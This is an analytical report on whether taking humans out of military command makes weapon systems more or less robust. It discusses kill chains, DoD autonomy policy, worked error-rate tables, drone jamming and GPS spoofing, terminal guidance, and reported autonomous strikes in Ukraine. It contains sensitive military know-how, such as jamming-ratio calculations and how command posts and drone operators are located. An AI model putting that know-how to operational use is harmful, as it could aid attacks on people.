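# Does removing humans from military command make the system more or less robust?

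## What robustness means in military command, and where people fit in

Command and control is the military's term for the people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to decide what forces do and to direct them. For most of history nearly all of it was people. Armed forces now hand a growing share to software, which sorts intelligence, proposes targets, flies drones and, in some weapons, chooses what to hit. One reason is speed. Another is that people, and the radio links between them and their machines, are weak points. An opponent can kill an operator, jam the link (drown its signal in noise), feed a headquarters false reports or give its staff more than they can handle. Taking the person out removes those weaknesses but adds others. Sensors may mistake a decoy for a real target, an opponent may corrupt the trained models, a flaw in a program is present in every copy, and mistakes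 can spread before anyone stops them. So it isn't obvious whether the system as a whole becomes more robust, and the answer probably differs from one part of it to the next.

Command and control are two jobs. Command means exercising authority, which includes setting the purpose, deciding what forces may attack and what they must spare, accepting the risk and answering for the result. Control means carrying out those decisions and making corrections as reports come in. For example, a general exercises command by forbidding strikes within a kilometre of a hospital, and an officer exercises control by checking each target's coordinates against that limit. A computer can do the officer's job faster. Command is harder to hand over, but a force can do so unintentionally. If staff look only at the few targets that a program ranks highest, the ranking has largely determined which targets will be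 attacked before the commander sees them.

### One attack, step by step

An attack is a sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain or, more drily, the detect-to-engage sequence. Picture a missile battery guarding an airfield.

The battery's radar picks up an echo, then another, and its computer joins them into a track, which gives one object's position, height, speed and heading. Machines took over this step, detection, long ago. SAGE, the network that ran American continental air defence from the late 1950s, automatically combined signals from scattered radars into tracks, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. People still decide where to point the radar and when to switch it on.

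Identification means finding out what the track is, such as a cruise missile, an airliner or a friendly jet coming home late. Software compares its speed, height and radio signals with a library of known types. A person can add information the library lacks, such as this morning's flight schedule or a phone call from a neighboring unit.

Many wrongful attacks start at this point. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of the misidentifications. The paper uses the figure to argue that AI could cut such errors. Perhaps it could, but the figure is weak support, because people presumably did most of the identifying and would then have made most of the mistakes however good they were at it. The paper also cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an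 Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. CNAS attributes the mistake to overload, as commanders faced aircraft and gunboats at once near a commercial airway, and suggests that better software for merging the data might have prevented it. This is a guess, and the ship already carried Aegis, the Navy's new automated combat system.

Deciding whether to shoot at an object is a separate step from identifying it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises the law of war as requiring an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A commander may also hold fire to save missiles or keep the battery hidden. Software helps by ranking the tracks by threat, showing which launchers can reach them and working out when to fire. SAGE gave its operators similar help, and they gave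 the order to fire.

Weapons often steer themselves through the last stretch of a strike. They have done so since May 1943, when the American "Fido" torpedo first went into combat and homed in on the sound of German submarines.

The next step is assessment. The radar can show that the track has vanished, but confirming that the fallen object was a missile takes wreckage, cameras or a report from somebody on the ground. A busy crew will be tempted to skip this check, but it would reveal a wrong identification, and without it a battery can keep repeating the same mistake.

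### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody is involved after the system is activated.

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems can work with a person in the loop or on the loop. According to CNAS, each has an automatic mode for raids too large for operators to handle and can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. CAPTOR, a mine that the United States fielded in 1979, operated with the human out of the loop. It sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any whose sound matched a hostile signature.

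Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The updated version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). The definition includes systems whose operators can override them, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even with a crew watching it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text changes the 2012 phrase "human operator" to "operator" but defines an operator as a person, which leaves the meaning almost unchanged.

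Under this definition, a weapon's classification depends on who picks the target, whether or not anyone can still intervene. The Pentagon calls a heat-seeking missile semi-autonomous because the pilot chose its target, even though the missile may be impossible to recall after launch. It applies the same label to the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. The bomb releases forty submunitions over a group of vehicles and each finds its own vehicle, but a person chose the group. The label seems harder to justify if the group is every vehicle in a valley. A News notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

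American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the Department of Defense's 2012 directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in the department's policy. Proposals to develop such weapons must pass a demanding review by senior officials unless an exemption applies. The design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department repeated that phrase in its summary of the 2023 version.

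People can exercise "appropriate" judgement long before an attack. The designers and commanders of American autonomous weapons have fixed in advance which classes of target the weapon may hit, how large an area it may search and for how long. Taking the person out of the loop therefore moves the human decision earlier, and the danger is that circumstances may change between that decision and the strike.

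A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. Because a person still selects the target, it falls outside the directive's definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, because it is a weapon system in its own right. The argument is strong for software that controls the process through to the strike, but weaker for a program that ranks targets for a staff with the time and information to disagree. For that kind of program, how often the staff disagree matters more than the label, because an analyst who approves every proposal is only nominally involved in the decision and adds nothing but delay.

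### Robust against what

Robustness is how well a system keeps doing what it should, and avoids doing what it should not, under faults, unfamiliar conditions and attack. A weapon that never fires will never hit a school bus, but it is not robust, because it will never hit its intended targets either. Officials often use the word without defining it. For instance, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential memorandum about AI in national security promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" but does not explain what "robust" means.

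Random faults, such as a chip failing, a cable coming loose or an operator misreading a digit, are the easiest to deal with. Testers can measure how often they happen, and a backup usually helps. If two independent checks each miss one error in 100, about one error in 10,000 will get past both. A person checking a machine's work is a backup of this kind, as long as the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If both work from the same blurred picture, they may miss the same errors, and the one-in-10,000 figure no longer holds.

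Unfamiliar conditions are harder, because an error rate measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Designers have often dealt with this by choosing where a system operates. According to CNAS, the CAPTOR mine ran very little risk of hitting the wrong target, mostly because of its surroundings. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and avoided them, so the mine only had to ignore surface ships and detect one kind of sound. The same mine would be less reliable in waters where an ally had not received the chart. CNAS also warns that current AI is brittle in unexpected circumstances. People may have most to offer here, since they can sometimes tell that a situation is unlike anything the planners anticipated.

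A system's error rate in testing may be a poor guide to its performance in war against an intelligent opponent. Faults occur at random, but an opponent looks for the input or moment at which the system does worst and exploits it repeatedly. Image-recognition software that errs once in 1,000 ordinary pictures might err nearly every time on a vehicle the enemy has disguised to fool it.

The system's attack surface is everything the opponent can reach, including the people, who read messages, get tired and work at a known address. It can also include suppliers. The same presidential memorandum orders departments to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The 2023 directive lists what may cause a weapon to fail, and Human Rights Watch notes that human error and faulty human-machine interaction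 come first, ahead of malfunctions and degraded communications. Although people can cause these failures, a person is also the usual remedy.

### Missed and wrongful engagements

A missed engagement is a failure to act against a real target or threat. A wrongful engagement is an attack on something the force should not have attacked. People who argue about autonomy often have different errors in mind. An officer under bombardment thinks of the missile that got through, while a lawyer thinks of an attack on a wedding party. Removing a person can reduce one error and increase the other, so calling a system "more robust" means little without the rates of both.

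In an example with invented numbers, a machine working alone attacks 2% of the non-targets it meets and misses 10% of the real targets. A reviewer who must approve each attack is then added, and passes 20% of the machine's wrong proposals and rejects 5% of its right ones. Wrongful attacks fall from 2% of non-targets to 0.4% (20% of 2%). Correct attacks also fall, from 90% of real targets to 85.5% (95% of 90%), so the share missed rises from 10% to 14.5%.

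Suppose next that the link to the reviewer is down 30% of the time, and that the machine cannot attack without approval. Attacks then happen only in the 70% of cases where the link works. Wrongful engagements drop further, to 0.28%, but correct attacks drop to just under 60%, so the force misses about 40% of its targets. The designers could instead let the machine decide alone whenever the link fails. Wrongful engagements would then be 0.88% (0.28% from the reviewed cases and 0.6% from the unreviewed ones), and the force would miss about 13% of its targets.

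For a force that meets 1,000 non-targets and 100 real targets, the four arrangements come out like this:

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Wrongful engagements, of 1,000 non-targets | Missed engagements, of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 20 | 10 |
| Reviewer, link always up | 4 | 14.5 |
| Reviewer, link down 30% of the time, no approval means no attack | 2.8 | about 40 |
| Reviewer, link down 30% of the time, machine then attacks alone | 8.8 | about 13 |

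With a perfect link, the reviewer looks well worth having, since there are 16 fewer wrongful attacks and between 4 and 5 more misses. With a poor link, the choice depends on how the commander weighs the two errors. Letting the machine carry on alone leads to 6 more wrongful attacks than holding fire, but 27 fewer misses. Holding fire is therefore the better rule only for someone who counts one wrongful attack as worse than 4.5 missed targets. Most commanders ought to weigh the errors that way in a raid on a town, but many would not when missiles are approaching their ship and one miss can sink it.

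The share of attacks that are wrongful depends as much on the surroundings as on the machine's error rates. With 100 targets and 1,000 non-targets, the lone machine makes 110 attacks, of which 20 are wrongful. With the same 100 targets and 10,000 non-targets, it makes 290 attacks, of which 200 are wrongful, even though its error rates are unchanged.

Two of the invented numbers are also too favorable to the human. The 20% figure applies only if the reviewer really looks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, would raise that figure. At 80%, the wrongful rate would rise back to 1.6%, and the system would still depend on the link. The 30% figure applies only if the link fails at random. An opponent with a jammer will use it during the attack, when the link may be down close to 100% of the time, and a rule of "no approval, no attack" would then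 let that opponent block the attack.

Pentagon leaders faced this choice with LOCAAS, a small flying munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. Its tests succeeded, but CNAS reports that the leadership declined to field it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing seemed too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link to an operator could have solved that problem, but it would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities. The United States fielded no version of the weapon, accepting that it would miss launchers as a result.

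### How far removal has gone

Officially, an American commander still makes the decision to strike, even when software does most of the preparation. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves). They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision, which would make it a decision-support system. Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon memo from January had described a broader role, with semi-autonomous agents for battle management and decision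 support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The two accounts are compatible if "execution" means helping people to carry out a strike. Neither account shows how much a commander can weigh when options arrive within seconds and more soon follow.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt by a memorandum of 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The aim is to spread drones and robots through the forces faster than the existing acquisition system can. Results from realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will determine which systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

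The command doesn't exist yet. The National Law Review calls it a concept and says the president could establish it under existing law, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it must be authorized by statute. A follow-up memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets a date of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. None of this takes the decision to attack away from a person. But according to the National Law Review, the Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, and Directive 3000.09 governs how much human approval those weapons will need.

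On 5 June 2026 the president ordered an update to that directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned about a rapid update. He asked what would offset the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

International rules specific to autonomous weapons are further off, and for now only the existing law of war applies to them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The experts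 will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, A News reported, so whether it will be binding is still undecided. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

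## Radio links: what remote control loses and onboard autonomy restores

A crew flying a drone by remote control depends on three radio signals. The command link carries the pilot's instructions to the aircraft, such as turn, climb or arm the warhead. The video link sends back the camera picture, usually with readings such as height and battery charge. The drone also works out its position from satellite navigation signals such as GPS. If the command link fails, the pilot can still watch the video but can't steer. Losing the video link means steering without seeing where the drone is going. If satellite navigation fails, the pilot has to find the way by looking at the ground in the video.

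An opponent can jam all three. He can also intercept the video if the crew has not encrypted it. Encryption doesn't hide the fact that someone is transmitting, so he may still trace the signal to the people sending it. Spoofing works best against satellite navigation, because a civilian receiver accepts any signal in the right format. False commands are harder to pass off, since a well-designed drone ignores instructions that lack the right key.

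Ukrainian jamming also frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones, according to the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, cited in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers for the report. Hills and buildings also cut the links, even without jamming.

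### The jamming ratio

Radio power thins out as it spreads. At twice the distance a receiver gets a quarter of the power, and at ten times the distance it gets a hundredth, so a jammer gains a great deal by being close. In open space, with nothing in the way, the ratio of jamming (J) to the operator's signal (S) at the drone is:

J/S = (jammer power × jammer gain) / (operator power × operator gain) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

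Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates its power towards the drone, and both distances are measured from the drone. Suppose the operator and jammer have equal power and gain, but the operator is 10 km away and the jammer is 1 km away. The distance ratio is 10, which is squared, so the drone receives 100 times as much noise as signal. To match the jammer, the operator would need 100 times the power or 100 times the gain.

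CSIS describes Russian units protecting valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. If the jammer and the operator transmit at equal power, a drone 300 metres from the jammer and 10 km from its operator receives the jammer's signal about 1,100 times more strongly. A jammer with a thousandth of the operator's power would therefore roughly match the operator's signal. An attacking drone normally flies away from its operator and towards the jammer, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds, when a pilot chasing a moving vehicle needs it most.

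The video link is harder to jam from the target's side because its receiver is with the operator. If the drone and the jammer are both about 10 km from the operator and transmit at equal power, their signals arrive equally strong. Satellite navigation is much easier to jam. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so a jammer 20 km from the drone is 1,000 times closer. Because received power falls with the square of distance, the jammer's signal would arrive a million times stronger than the satellite's if both transmitted at equal power.

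A link can survive a ratio above 1. Radios can hop between frequencies or spread a signal across many of them, and satellite receivers can recover a signal well below the surrounding noise. The X2 drone, which the American manufacturer Skydio designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming made it unreliable in Ukraine. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a successor that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

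### Interception and spoofing since 2009

In the best-known interception, militants in Iraq captured live video from American Predator drones with a commercial program costing about $26, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009. American troops had found the recordings on a detained militant's laptop. Officials told the newspaper that the government had known about the unencrypted link since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s, but the Pentagon had assumed local opponents would not know how to exploit it. The officials had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone. The video could still show people on the ground whether a drone was watching them, though it is unclear how often this helped anyone escape.

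Two years later Iran displayed a captured RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, largely intact. How it came down is disputed. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS positions. He said this made the drone land in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

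There are good reasons to doubt the engineer's story. Military receivers can use an encrypted satellite signal that outsiders can't simply forge, and an aircraft of this kind would normally also carry inertial sensors, which track its movement without an outside signal. His story could still be true, because jamming might have forced the receiver back onto the civilian signal. No public evidence has settled the matter, and the capture alone is weak evidence for the claimed method.

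In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin showed that it was possible to spoof a drone. At White Sands in New Mexico they sent false GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone from more than half a kilometre away. The signals made the drone appear to be climbing, so the autopilot flew it downwards, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground. The drone relied on civilian GPS, so the trial is little evidence about whether an RQ-170 could be spoofed. It does show that a human backup can be useful, because the safety pilot could see the drone directly and didn't have to rely on GPS.

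### What a drone does when the link drops

Designers have to choose in advance whether a drone that loses its radio link will hover and wait, land, fly home or hold its course. Hovering suits a brief interruption but uses up the battery within range of enemy guns. Flying home requires reliable position data, a weakness the Iranian engineer claimed to have exploited. An opponent with a jammer can also choose when to trigger the drone's lost-link response.

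The VGI-9, a guidance system that Ukrainian manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used, has a cruise mode for crossing jammed areas on the way to the target. The pilot's screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. When interference builds up, the pilot steadies the drone and switches on the mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then regains control and looks for a target, so the software does not choose one in this mode.

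Software can also replace much of satellite navigation by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground, or by estimating the drone's movement from how the scene shifts between frames. Ukraine's long-range attack drones must cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide, and CSIS reports that their routes usually contain more than 1,000 waypoints. In a 2024 demonstration, Shield AI's V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, passed a test against seven jammers running at once. It later flew 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. This account of the V-BAT relies on discussions with Shield AI, which was selling the aircraft.

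All of this leaves people in charge of targeting, so resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, as Outlook India points out.

### Terminal guidance, step by step

Terminal guidance deals with the last stretch, where the jamming ratio is at its worst. The details vary between products, but the sequence that Bondar describes for VGI-9 and for a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, runs roughly like this:

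1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by video and finds a target.
2. The pilot marks the target and flips a switch. On The Fourth Law's display, a red square appears around it.
3. The onboard computer takes over. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network (a program trained on examples) keeps refining the target's outline.
4. The drone enters the jammed zone and the link drops. The tracker needs nothing from the pilot, so the attack continues. If the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections.
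5. The drone flies into whatever the tracker is following.

According to CSIS, such software can recognise and lock on to a target from about 1 km away on average in combat, and from up to 2 km in good conditions. This is well outside a 300-metre jamming bubble. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame writes in Salon that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link but still hit its target in this way. The target, which an operator had selected, was probably a Russian tank.

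Russia now builds a simple version into a cheap, mass-produced drone called the Molniya. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. Its tracker follows a moving object that contrasts with the background, but does not classify it. This makes the software cheap and hard to disrupt, but if the operator locks on to a farm vehicle after mistaking it for a military one, nothing on board can correct the mistake.

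Manufacturers' claims about this kind of guidance should be treated with some caution. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the more expensive Lancet, has said the weapon hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and its reported upgrades suggested that AI handled the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who looked at the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. They are on the other side of the war, but the example shows how hard it is to tell from a video of a successful strike whether a person or software was steering.

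### How good are the hit rates?

Bondar's first CSIS report, published in March 2025, put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it (Breaking Defense, 2025). As support, Bondar says that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. A company that makes guidance modules has an interest in a high number. Soldiers have less reason to exaggerate, but their impressions are no substitute for a count of flights under similar conditions.

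Bondar also reports that, according to frontline operators, most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those pilots achieve, below the "three to four times" in the report's summary. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from making average pilots perform like excellent ones, which is valuable to an army short of trained people but is a different benefit from overcoming jamming.

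Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. If those few went to stronger units or were used on easier targets, that would also explain some of the difference in success rates. CSIS also reports that these drones need only one or two attempts per target, where crews previously used eight or nine. This is roughly consistent with the success rates, since 15% means about seven drones per hit and 75% means fewer than two. But the two claims probably come from the same people, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is correct.

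A large gain is still plausible, because the link fails most often in the stretch of flight that the software takes over. A twofold improvement over competent pilots would be worthwhile. But the figures measure only missed engagements and include no rate of wrongful ones, so a drone that struck the wrong lorry exactly where the pilot had locked on could easily be recorded as a success. Bondar adds that crews expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on a chosen point, which is accurate enough for a tank in a field but much less so for a vehicle parked outside a clinic.

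### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming while a human pilot controls the attack. As it flies, it unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool, which carries commands and video as light. There is no radio control link to jam or trace, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. Both Russia and Ukraine turned to these drones after having trouble with machine learning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

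Bondar notes that the fibre adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight, whereas the Molniya's tracker resists jamming comparably well without the added weight. The length of the spool limits the range, and the fibre can snag on a tree or break. Each drone also needs a pilot for the whole mission.

Still, fibre-optic control weakens the argument that jamming forces an army to take people out of the decision. Within the fibre's range, jammers can't disrupt the link, and a person can turn the drone away in the last second. The case for removing that person needs other reasons, such as targets beyond the fibre's range or too few pilots for the number of drones.

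### The cases nearest to full autonomy

Terminal guidance doesn't help if the link drops before the pilot has found a target. To continue the mission, the drone has to search for a target and choose it without the pilot. Several drones may already have done this in combat, but the evidence is uneven and comes mostly from people with a stake in whether the claims are believed.

The V2U, a Russian attack drone with an estimated range of 40 to 60 km, is probably the best-supported example. Ukrainian military intelligence said it can search for and select targets by itself, according to *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025). It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, and Russia has reportedly flown it in groups of two to about six. McAuliffe writes that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer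 had the external communications equipment an operator would need.

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and adds that it has kept doing so despite civilian casualties. "Likely" seems about right. A drone without a control link can't receive orders in flight, and it would be odd to install the computer just to fly a fixed route. But while wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, it is much harder to establish from it that the software selected a particular victim. The technical analysis also comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the drone's maker.

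The evidence from Ukraine is thinner. In a report that surfaced on 10 June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones to find and attack targets after losing their communications link, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* repeats his account. McAuliffe describes what may be the same episode, an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, and notes reports that the drones were following a program. If so, they may not have selected targets themselves. On this evidence, Kokhanovskyy's account is a developer's claim about his own field and shouldn't carry much weight. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, separately said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio connection.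 According to McAuliffe, he gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

#### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

A Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated the strike, and other outlets' summaries of its findings differ on what role people played. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded the drone was fully autonomous. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had sent it to that petrol station and the software chose only the final target there, probably propane tanks. McAuliffe accordingly treats the strike as a less complete form of autonomy than the V2U's.

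These accounts are compatible if "fully autonomous" means nobody was steering, but they differ on whether anyone had chosen the target. An attack on a chosen petrol station might not even count as autonomous under the standard that classifies the CBU-105 bomb as semi-autonomous.

The physical evidence is fairly good. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian investigators found cameras but no antennas for an operator, no radio transmissions from the group of about six drones, and Jetson Orin computers. One computer was unencrypted and held terrain images, along with code that the investigators said showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. The code is the important part because, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains, a missing antenna alone would also fit a drone flying a fixed route to fixed coordinates.

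The evidence has gaps, however. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Outlook India adds that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

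Even if every finding is correct, the strike is an odd example of a machine choosing wrongly. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. The software may have recognised the propane tanks but flown badly. A pilot with working video might have avoided the building and hit the tanks, perhaps killing more people. On most accounts, humans decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

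#### A Swedish trial and Bondar's verdict

The Swedish trial of January 2026 took place in far more controlled conditions, at a test range. A small drone from BAE Systems Bofors, with onboard AI from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's limits, including a hand-drawn map, and one of them pressed the start button, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

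The connection stayed up throughout, and a pilot stood by but never had to step in, an arrangement this report calls having a person on the loop. The trial shows that a small aircraft can carry software able to detect, rank and attack targets, at least once and on a range with no civilians. It didn't test the drone with the link jammed, which is the situation that makes armies want such software.

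Bondar told a webinar that technology for operating drones with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily. The webinar was apparently CSIS's *Unmanned Systems, U.S. Drone Investment, and Lessons from Ukraine*, on 30 November 2026. This is consistent with her view of the V2U, because an army can send a drone to hunt for targets on its own well before the drone is good at it, particularly if the army is willing to accept the civilian casualties.

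### What goes with the link

The longer a drone flies without a link, the more human control a force gives up, because more can change before the drone strikes. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 1 km away hits about 36 seconds later, while a V2U flying 60 km would be on its own for 36 minutes.

Without a radio link, commanders first lose the ability to recall a drone. A commander may learn that the vehicles ahead belong to a friendly unit, or that a ceasefire has begun, and have no way to call off the drone. Designers have a motive to leave out a recall channel, since an opponent could attack any channel that can stop a drone.

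The drone also stops receiving new information. Its terrain images and target list date from before launch, and no one can tell it that the enemy has left a building and families have moved back in. One Ukrainian expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that a drone sent 200 km by itself could make an error on the way and attack friendly troops or civilians. He therefore expects an operator to remain necessary in the medium term, if only to guide the drone to the right area.

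A pilot also gets a second look at the target during the approach. A vehicle that fills a few pixels at 1 km becomes much clearer at 100 metres, and the pilot may notice a red cross, a child or a wooden decoy. An onboard classifier also gets a better picture as it approaches, and could in principle break off the attack. But it can only compare the image with what its designers trained it to recognise, and the Molniya's simple tracker doesn't even do that. The pilot's second look is limited too, because a clearer view won't deter a pilot who intends to hit a petrol station, and jamming may cut the video just as the picture becomes useful.

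Losing the video also makes it harder to assess the strike afterwards. Unless another drone is watching, the crew may never find out whether their drone hit a tank, a tractor or an empty field. A force that relies on such drones can estimate how many targets it missed from the enemy equipment still in action, but it has no comparable way to count strikes on the wrong targets.

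## Operators and headquarters as targets

The radio signal that steers a drone can also reveal where its operator is. Receivers in two places each take a bearing on the signal, and the transmitter is roughly where the bearings cross. The opponent can then send one drone to look for the crew and another to attack them.

Russia's Rubicon Center systematically targets Ukrainian drone operators. Russia's defence minister created it in August 2024 to develop drones, train crews and fight. Its combat detachments typically attack Ukrainian drone teams and supply routes, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 by spring 2026, and a standard detachment now includes two teams that search for radio emissions. Each unit specialises in one kind of Ukrainian drone, such as reconnaissance drones or heavy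 drones that carry several explosives, RFE/RL reports. The Financial Times, cited in prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, reported that Rubicon detects operators up to 10 km from the front.

Pilots are worth hunting because they are much harder to replace than drones, as a Ukrainian operator pointed out in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025). How many the Russians have killed is unclear. Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026) repeats an unverified report that one Ukrainian brigade lost 70% of its drone operators in a week. Better evidence comes from Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine held until early 2025. Two commanders told CNN that a well-trained Russian unit had suddenly changed the battle there by hunting supply vehicles and drone operators, according to a report that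 the American station KTVZ republished.

Russia's hunting of Ukrainian drone operators hasn't decided the war. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka told the Foreign Policy Research Institute that they lost some ground because they could no longer supply their infantry and drone positions, but the institute adds that Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, has not produced a breakthrough. Ukrainian crews have adapted by hiding better, changing launch sites and hunting Russian operators in turn.

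### How command posts give themselves away

A headquarters is harder to hide than a drone crew. *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* (Ullrich and Moriarty, 2024) summarises a Ukrainian manual for battalion command posts, which usually sit 2 to 5 km behind the front. A transmission from a high-power radio often draws fire in less than 15 minutes. Wi-Fi routers, satellite internet dishes and soldiers coming and going also give a post away, and so can villagers who talk about it.

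The enemy usually gets a command post's approximate location from its emissions, then sends a drone to look for the post itself. Ukrainian units interfere with both steps by placing antennas well away from the staff, working in basements and building decoys. A decoy may include a fake radio transmitter, washing on a line and a pot lid painted white to resemble a Starlink dish.

The best-known series of attacks on headquarters hit Russian forces around the airfield at Chornobaivka, near Kherson. Ukraine struck command posts there 22 times in eight months of 2022, according to *The Graveyard of Command Posts* (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023). The targets included the headquarters of two Russian armies, and Ukrainian officials say one strike killed Lieutenant General Yakov Rezantsev, commander of the 49th Combined Arms Army.

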